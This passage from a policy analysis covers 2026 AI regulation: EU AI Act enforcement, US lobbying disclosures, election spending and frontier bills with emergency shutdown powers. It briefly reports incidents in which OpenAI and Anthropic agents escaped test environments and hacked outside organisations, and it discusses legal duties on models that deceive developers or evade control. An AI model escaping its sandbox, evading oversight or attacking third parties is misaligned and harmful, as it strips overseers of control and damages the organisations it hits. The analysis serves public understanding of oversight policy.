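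The selection explanation does better if we count the cost to industry as a whole. The high-risk duties would have affected banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers across Europe, while the systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of developers. The regulation's recitals cite a "significant increase in implementation costs" as a reason for the delay. Duties postponed explicitly because of cost are the kind of evidence the selection explanation needs, but these duties concerned familiar harms. Colorado's legislators had made a similar choice when they abandoned a broad law on discrimination while frontier laws survived elsewhere.

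A simpler reason is that the code was finished and the standards were not. This explains the delay well, but the Commission also proposed to drop the registration of some systems and to relieve companies of training their staff. Neither duty depended on standards, and the Commission objected to both as burdensome. Concern about cost therefore also influenced the package.

Commercial interests point in much the same direction. European manufacturers gained from the special treatment of machinery, while most developers with systemic-risk models are American. Pressure from Washington is a less convincing explanation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes growing criticism of EU digital rules from the Trump administration, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google. If that pressure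 had determined the contents of the AI regulation, the duties that fall mainly on American developers should have been among the first removed.

### Enforcement begins

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address, and mentions recent public concern about "AI acting outside human control".

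That concern followed one of the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who advised the office to start with the few most capable developers. Touzet suggested addressing cyber risks first, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

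The EU AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A duty that requires little of developers may burden them even less in practice if few officials can check whether they comply.

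The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

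The copyright duties cover far more companies, so the difference in numbers does not mean that officials cared more about copyright. But poor compliance with a fairly simple disclosure duty supports the idea that developers found openness about training data especially harmful to their interests.

In October the Commission's inquiries extended to loss of control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office's questions to leading developers included whether their models ran in environments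 the models could not escape.

Lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents had escaped during tests. Legislators had said the exemption was meant to support innovation and respect scientific freedom. The voluntary code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but it cannot extend the law.

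The exemption is the best European evidence that concern for innovation limited the rules on misalignment. EU law does include a duty to manage loss of control, and legislators probably were not thinking of escaping agents when they protected research. But a misaligned model can do harm before anyone sells it, and a broad exemption for testing might keep the AI Office from using its powers at that stage. If the lawyers are right, the duty does not apply when developers lose control of a model in the laboratory.

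## What lobbying registers show, 2023–2026

Meta, xAI and Google publicly objected to Europe's code of practice. Companies also try to influence AI laws in private, and lobbying registers are the main official record of that work. Most registers show a good deal about who is lobbying and on which bills, but not how much companies spend on each subject. Those figures would help show whether money determines which risks governments regulate.

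### Disclosure rules in four places

Lobbying disclosure rules vary by country. In the US, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies with their own lobbyists, and firms that lobby for clients, to report every quarter. They choose codes for general issue areas, such as defence or copyright, and describe the specific issues in their own words.

| Place | Who reports | Money | Subjects and contacts |
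|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Companies with their own lobbyists, and lobbying firms | One total per quarter, to the nearest $10,000 | Issue codes, free text, and the chambers and agencies contacted |
| California | Employers of lobbyists, and lobbying firms | Quarterly payments | Bill numbers and agencies |
| European Union | Organisations that want to influence EU institutions | A yearly estimate, usually as a range | Laws of interest, while commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings |
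| Britain | Only consultants who lobby ministers or top officials for clients | None | Client names, while departments publish ministers' meetings |

A US filer does not have to say whether it supports or opposes a bill, or which officials it met. It must list an employee as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time lobbying, so a chief executive who occasionally calls a senator need not be listed. In Britain, a company's own staff can lobby ministers without registering. When the heads of three AI companies discussed existential risk with Rishi Sunak in May 2023, the rules required only an entry in an official list of meetings, with a few words on the purpose. None of these registers covers a company's research grants or its general advertising.

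### An Anthropic filing, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 is more detailed than many. It covers work under seven issue codes and names seven lobbyists, who contacted the House, the Senate, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The company spent $1.97 million on lobbying that quarter, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

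| Issue code | Entries | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | 25 | Every subject in the filing |
| Science and technology | 25 | The same text again |
| Defence | 18 | The same text without health care, jobs and children |
| Labour | 4 | AI and the workforce, with three bills on jobs |
| Consumer safety | 2 | Two bills on children and AI |
| Energy | 1 | Energy infrastructure for AI |
| Health | 1 | AI in health care |

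Nine of the 25 entries under the computer industry are general. "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", for example, could cover a testing duty, a pre-emption clause or a technical standard. The other 16 are a Commerce Department rule on exporting AI chips, 12 numbered bills, the annual defence bill, the federal budget and a bill without a number, the AI National Security Safeguards Act. Two of the numbered bills concern military AI. The MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act concern export controls, and Anthropic links the AI OVERWATCH Act to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

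Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic had focused its lobbying for the quarter on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. In the company's filing for that quarter, the word "safety" appears only in the name of a package of bills on children's internet use.

The form has one box for money, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on each subject. Congress.wiki, a website that ranks lobbying clients by issue, splits each filing's total evenly between the issues. Dividing Anthropic's $1.97 million evenly between the seven issue codes gives health care about $281,000, while dividing it between all 76 entries gives the three that mention health care about $78,000. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because one lobbyist may raise five subjects in a single meeting.

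Counting codes can mislead too. Anthropic's (2026) filing for January to March reported $1.56 million under only three codes, but its text already mentioned health care, energy, jobs and children, which could look like four new fields by the summer if only the codes were counted. Anthropic had changed how it filled in the form more than what it lobbied about.

### How much companies spend

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in Washington in 2023, almost three times the 2022 figure, and 462 in 2024 (ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). Lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). More than 100 newcomers hired lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, as Oprysko (2026) reports in *K-Street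 AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*.

*Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone whose filing mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, even once in a long list. A lobbyist who has worked on cloud computing for ten years would therefore be counted after mentioning AI in a single filing.

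The table gives total federal lobbying from April to June 2026, using Issue One's figures.

| Company | Spending |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But Meta also lobbies on content moderation, privacy, taxes and trade, so its total is a poor measure of its spending on AI. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI are more useful because nearly all their lobbying involves AI. Anthropic's spending has grown fastest, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than four times that a year later (Fortune, 2026).

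Published totals often disagree. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report, puts Google's spending in the first half of 2026 at about $6.5 million, but the quarterly figures that Fortune and Issue One give for Alphabet add up to about $9.4 million. Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, which probably explains the gap. POGO, a government watchdog, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so from July to September, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside firms reported. Comparing Issue One's second-quarter figure with POGO's third-quarter figure would exaggerate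 the growth.

Spending by creators' bodies, child-safety groups and AI safety groups is harder to add up, because no issue code identifies them and a music or film association may report lobbying on both piracy and trade in the same filing. The best available comparison is the number of AI lobbyists. Public Citizen found that the US Chamber of Commerce had the most in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or their trade associations, so at most nine were unions, charities or campaign groups.

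Filings do not always show whether lobbying by funders of AI safety work concerns AI. Legis1, a service that summarises filings, describes two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each disclosing that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund spent $110,000 with the same lobbying firm. Neither report gave a subject. The fund's parent organisation supports work on AI risk and many unrelated causes, so the lobbying may have had nothing to do with AI.

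### Which risks the filings name

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers October to December 2025, is much shorter than Anthropic's. The company reported $890,000 and described its subjects in a few words each: artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It listed no bills, although US law asks filers to name them where practicable. Some of its earlier filings did name bills, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists several of these, including one on how federal agencies should manage AI risks.

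An advocacy organisation with a Delaware address was much more explicit. Its *Lobbying Report*, signed by Jeffrey Starr (2026), refers to "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". The table shows the number of issue codes under which each filer named each of four subjects.

| Filing | Issue codes | Copyright | Privacy | Pre-emption | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
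| OpenAI, October–December 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starr's organisation, April–June 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three filings are too few to represent the industry, and the zeros are the least reliable part of the table because a filing can cover a subject without naming it. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) calls pre-emption a dominant lobbying subject of 2025. OpenAI had asked the White House for it that March, and House Republican leaders tried to add it to the defence bill during the quarter that OpenAI's filing covers. If OpenAI's lobbyists discussed pre-emption, the words "artificial intelligence" were enough to cover it. Anthropic could similarly have discussed loss of control under "reliability" or "oversight". A filing can also list a bill by number without naming the bill's subject.

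AI safety groups have more reason to be explicit, since their purpose is to warn about catastrophe. According to Legis1, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored California's SB 1047, listed "mitigating catastrophic risks" as its subject in seven of eight filings. But the Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), another safety group, used a general phrase about issues related to artificial intelligence. A search for "catastrophic risk" would therefore miss some of the groups most concerned with it.

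Starr's filing also shows how advocates present misalignment to Congress. They listed the sentence about superintelligence under defence, trade and science, alongside bills on chip exports, whistleblowers, incident reporting and the evaluation of advanced AI. Under the budget code, they requested funding for research on AI alignment and control and for the government's AI testing centre. Their lobbyists included two former members of Congress and former aides to politicians of both parties. The filing shows that someone outside government was paying professionals to raise misalignment with legislators, and that they framed much of that work as a security issue.

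### Allies on copyright, rivals on safety

Companies that disagree about safety rules can still work together on copyright. In March 2025 the coalition AI Progress (2025) answered the White House's request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney and OpenAI. They asked officials to affirm that training on publicly available works was fair use, to reject any compulsory licensing, and to stop governments from forcing companies to disclose datasets, algorithms or source code.

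The coalition framed these requests almost entirely as a matter of innovation. It argued that limits on training data would hand leadership in AI to other countries, and called compulsory licensing "unnecessary, unworkable, and anti-innovation". It also argued against openness on security grounds, saying that bad actors could exploit details of how companies had trained their models. The letter does not discuss catastrophic risk.

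Six months earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic had cautiously favoured it. Anthropic supported SB 53 later in 2025. This did not contradict the coalition's letter, because SB 53 requires a company to publish its safety procedures but not its training data. The same companies divided again over the European code of practice, which Meta refused to sign.

Anthropic's position on innovation depended on the subject. On copyright, it joined companies that described new duties as a threat to American leadership, but on catastrophic risk it argued that a disclosure law would barely burden responsible developers. The companies' legal exposure explains this pattern better than a general belief that regulation harms innovation. All of them had trained models on large amounts of other people's work, but they differed in how much safety testing they already did and wanted their competitors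 to do.

Creators' organisations have their own coalition, CreativeFuture, which represents more than 500 companies and organisations. In a letter to the White House on its behalf, Vitale (2025) accused AI companies of using "the pretext of winning the global AI arms race with China" to avoid the usual rules. She added that the creative community supported AI innovation, and pointed out that the companies which copied creators' work had complained about Chinese firms copying theirs. Anthropic's later filing, which mentions distillation repeatedly, shows that the industry still wanted federal help with that complaint.

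Vitale quotes a submission by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted the law to punish people who cause harm with AI rather than burden developers with preventing "what if" scenarios. Vitale objected on behalf of film studios, whose characters had already appeared in AI-generated images. The firm's argument is even weaker for misalignment, because no user is at fault if a misaligned system acts on its own.

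### Political committees in the 2026 elections

Companies can also try to influence who gets elected by giving to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that by late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. In July, Quartz (2026) had put the industry's commitments through super PACs at $265 million or more, but commitments may include money not yet paid. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less than $6 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

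The largest of the new committees was Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favoured lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that this side's spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Meta set up separate committees, including one for California.

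On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safety rules. The company also set up a committee funded by its employees, who may each give up to $5,000 a year.

The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting him, while Leading the Future attacked him (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. The result may have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring frontier AI laws, but it is weak evidence that AI money decides elections, because both sides spent heavily and Lasher had the retiring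 congressman's support.

The advertisements had little to do with innovation or catastrophe. One from Leading the Future's network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, although a Palantir co-founder had donated to the network. Public First Action spent about $100,000 on an advertisement praising Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who had called government oversight "essential to address the real harms AI can cause" in a survey of candidates. Campaign Legal Center compares the AI donors with the cryptocurrency industry, whose committees in 2024 mostly ran advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Campaigners chose messages to sway local voters, so the advertisements show which candidates the donors wanted but not what the public thinks about AI.

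### Two charges of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics accuse AI companies of seeking it both by talking about innovation to avoid rules and by talking about catastrophe to obtain rules that will burden their rivals.

Campaign Legal Center makes the first charge, arguing that a small group of donors is drowning out the public. Tech Oversight, another campaign group, says that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies pushing for blanket pre-emption. The copyright coalition's behavior is also evidence for this charge, because its members described disclosure as a threat to innovation when it could expose them to lawsuits.

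Despite the lobbying, the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025, and California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws. Companies may also be spending in response to regulation rather than preventing it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that companies were spending record amounts because Americans were "demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation". If he is right, a rise in lobbying could mean the industry is losing. But legislators weakened both SB 1047 and SB 53 in response to objections, and the registers cannot show how much worse the industry would have done without its lobbyists. Researchers who looked for regulatory capture in public comments found little sign of it, but comments are only one way to influence policy.

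Steinhauser also told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million disproves this, and it is the main reason for the second charge, which James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, made to the New York Post: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." The draft executive order that leaked in November 2025 had included the same accusation. Economists have long taken the idea seriously because licensing rules have often protected established firms from new ones.

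We can test whether companies use safety law against their rivals by asking who would bear the costs of the rules they supported. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most capable models could have kept new competitors out. But OpenAI later opposed SB 1047 and asked for pre-emption, which would be odd if it wanted to use safety law this way. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts start-ups from its main duties but applies to Anthropic.

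The subtler charge that SB 53 favoured Anthropic is harder to dismiss. The law largely formalised what Anthropic already did, so complying took it less new work than it would take a large rival that had neither published a safety framework nor tested its models. Whether this is regulatory capture or a fair way to stop developers from competing by cutting back on safety depends mostly on whether the law's requirements reduce a real danger, and lobbying records contain no evidence about that.

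Anthropic's commercial interest is easier to see in export controls. Six of the 25 entries in its filing mention export controls or distillation, and strict rules on either would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia sells the restricted chips, so it would benefit from looser controls. Export controls also have a serious security rationale, and a company can believe in that rationale while profiting from the controls.

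Both charges also assume that a company's argument is suspect because the company gains from it. Economists call an alliance in which one side wants a rule on principle and the other for profit "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that favoured banning Sunday sales of alcohol in parts of the United States. The bootleggers' profits did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Safety groups with no product to sell asked for stricter rules than Anthropic did, and some start-ups with no frontier model opposed those rules on grounds of innovation, so the companies that benefit from each argument are not the only ones making it.

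## Catastrophic risk in US federal policy, 2026

In March 2026, White House officials were still advising Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. In June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to security agencies before release. The order was a drastic shift for the administration, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). By September, senators from both parties were discussing a federal power to block a release.

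### The Mythos restriction

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability, though no law required this restriction. The organisations could use the model to secure their software before attackers had a similar tool.

An analysis on the legal site Mondaq says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the June order, because such models could find serious software flaws and exploit them at scale on their own. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, officials had reportedly argued for months about whether these dangers justified government involvement. Mythos may therefore have settled this dispute in favour of the security officials.

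Mythos fit Birkland's conditions for a shock that opens a policy window much better than the extinction warnings of 2023 had. Hospitals and banks already suffered cyberattacks, so the harm was clear, and there were agencies whose job was to prevent it. Anthropic had also held back its best product, which made its warning more credible than a signature on a letter, although the restriction also advertised what the product could do.

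### From ninety days to thirty

Trump planned to sign an AI executive order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several prominent technology executives had objected, and quotes Trump: "I didn’t like certain aspects of it." Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* mentions concerns that the earlier version could hinder American competitiveness.

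According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the May draft of the order would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", allows 30.

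Developers may refuse to take part in the voluntary framework. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order states it is not meant to create mandatory licensing or approval before release. Latham & Watkins (2026) adds that agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, and that Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency among the agencies given work under the order.

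The order covers only one kind of misuse, hacking. Agencies decide which models to examine by running classified tests of their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that pursued aims of its own, would not qualify on those grounds. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (Wang, 2026), an article for a Chinese military news site, argues that Trump's officials have narrowed AI governance from broad safety questions to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The article comes from a rival state, but the order's text supports this claim. Wang also predicts that the standard could become less voluntary in practice, because companies would come under pressure to prove that their models meet it.

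There are signs that he was right. By late July, a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu referred to "recent White House clampdowns" on advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. If officials could restrict models despite an order that disclaimed licensing, the executives had good reason to fight over the length of a voluntary review.

The change from 90 days to 30 is one of the best federal examples of selection, because an objection about competitiveness came between the earlier draft and the lighter provision. Interests explain the change just as well, since the people who objected ran technology companies and had access to the president.

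A security frame can also favour speed over caution. Within a week of the order, Trump issued a memo telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. He also told agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. That protects the models from theft but does not stop them from misbehaving when their owners run them.

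### The Great American AI Act

Two days after the order, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page discussion draft that proposed federal duties for frontier developers. Only a year earlier, the chairman of the House commerce committee had credited Obernolte with helping to write the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Both lawmakers evidently still framed AI policy in terms of innovation and protection. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Obernolte describes a framework that "promotes innovation" and "protects Americans from emerging risks". Trahan promised to meet AI's challenges "without smothering American innovation".

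The sponsors had wide ambitions. According to DLA Piper (2026), they folded in earlier bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centres. But the frontier rules came first. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), catastrophic risk has the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in California's SB 53, and the harm must come from a model that does one of the following:

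- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covered loss of control as well as misuse, but it largely left out the danger that had prompted Trump's order two days earlier. A cyberattack counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so the definition might not have covered a criminal directing a model to attack a power grid.

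The draft's incident reporting rules were stricter than SB 53's. Developers would have had to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 15 days, whereas California requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured. They would also have had to report a failure of a model's safeguards. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they managed the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company.

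Every six months, these large developers would also have had to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditor, which SB 53 does not require, would have seen unredacted records and judged whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

The draft defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. An auditor would have had to weigh innovation against mass death for each model. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could justify substantial risk under this standard. Analysts have some basis for estimating the damage from a cyberattack, but there is no accepted way to calculate the probability that a model will escape control.

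Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with the much lower caps in the state laws. He also notes that no federal agency would have had a veto over a model's release.

### What the states would have lost

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, and enforced general laws. State attorneys general could also have chosen to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal rules.

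The timing favoured developers. Pre-emption would apparently have begun as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks and undergo their first audits. Pre-emption and the federal transparency and audit duties would all have expired after three years, so the federal duties replacing the main state ones might have operated for only two years.

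The clause also reached well beyond frontier models. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, the clause would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. Creators would have lost a disclosure law and received nothing in exchange, since the draft, as Zweifel-Keegan observes, does not address copyright or data scraping. A bipartisan House task force had discussed both issues, and the White House had suggested collective licensing.

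The draft did not mention discrimination or bias either, which Zweifel-Keegan attributes to Republican hostility to the subject. He says it left out child-safety rules because the House commerce committee was already working on a separate package. Obernolte and Trahan's draft is almost the reverse of what the exclusion explanation predicts, which is a bill that covers copyright, bias and children but ignores catastrophe.

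### Safety groups, unions and libertarians

Safety groups were divided over a bill that gave them much of what they wanted. In Roll Call's report, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed pre-emption, saying a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan.

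In its conditions for a federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also objects to relying on private auditors. It says that no independent market for such audits exists yet, so the government should do the checking first and hand it over gradually. This seems right for misalignment in particular, because even the methods of testing for it are unsettled. The draft would also have made licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct, which might attract firms to the work but would weaken their reason to be careful.

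Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan said the draft protected workers, but its worker-protection section consisted mostly of layoff disclosures, employment forecasts, a forecasting competition and studies. These were mild requirements of the kind that critics of frontier laws complain about, and employers would have faced no new limits on replacing or monitoring staff.

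Libertarians have reason to dislike the proposed oversight itself. The revenue threshold of $500 million a year addresses much of Broughel's complaint that licensing hurts small competitors, because few start-ups earn that much. His complaint about intrusive audits is harder to answer, because auditors would have been entitled to see whatever they reasonably needed, including trade secrets. Wang describes a Republican faction that wanted no controls at all.

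### An emergency brake

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, without the parts on the workforce, education and research. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and four of the six sat on the House commerce committee, one of two committees that would consider the bill (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The table uses the bill text and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

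| | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Audits every six months | Yearly compliance audits, plus continuing assessment of developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
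| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically on developing AI models | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

The main addition was the emergency order. If the commerce secretary made a preliminary finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. He would normally have to warn the developer first and let it fix the problem. After a full written finding, he could issue a 90-day order and renew it on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to a federal court in Washington.

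Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this power would cover models still in the laboratory, whereas the European AI Act exempts testing before release. An order on one model would also cover modified versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The sponsors dealt with misalignment more directly than they had in June. Developers would have to report a model that deceived them to subvert their controls, under conditions much like those in SB 53. The sponsors also added help with a "cyber weapon" to the definition of catastrophic risk, which had left out such help to human attackers.

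Other changes favoured developers. They no longer had to explain in the framework how they would manage a model circumventing oversight during internal use, and a safeguard failure alone no longer required a report. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Federal officials would be able to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under the emergency section. After the White House clampdowns, developers might well have preferred a strong power with deadlines and hearings to an undefined power with neither.

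Several critics of the June draft preferred the new bill. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the emergency power as unique and recalled the criticism of the earlier pre-emption clause. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits, praised the narrower pre-emption and strong auditing in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The sponsors gained support after making their bill stricter in one important respect, which a simple version of the selection explanation would not predict.

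### The OpenAI incident in July

That same week, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped during testing and hacked an outside organisation. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm.

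Lieu framed the bill around loss of control, warning that powerful systems could "go rogue" or "resist human intervention". His bill was clearly a response to the incident. It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act was. Its official summary describes emergency orders, and the summary's file name is dated 21 July, apparently the day the hack became public. Its sponsors had also spent seven weeks revising the June draft. The incident probably helped them argue for the emergency power but is unlikely to have given them the idea.

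Neither the disclosure nor the new bills led to a quick vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Three senators without a text

Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who had proposed the Senate version of the 2025 ban on state AI laws, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

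The senators were considering a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Congress would also override state AI laws. These ideas resemble SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, and go further than SB 53.

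Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That is purely a security frame, centred on weapons, with no mention of a model acting against its developer's wishes. A duty to prevent catastrophic risk could still cover misalignment if that risk were defined broadly enough, but the senators had published no text. They disagreed mainly over who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them.

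Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. A present harm thus took the committee's time from catastrophic risk, the reverse of what critics had feared in 2023, when they warned that talk of extinction would push present harms off the agenda. Parents whose children had been harmed could press senators in person, and child-safety bills already existed. Cruz's explanation does not show whether he also needed time because the frontier talks were going badly.

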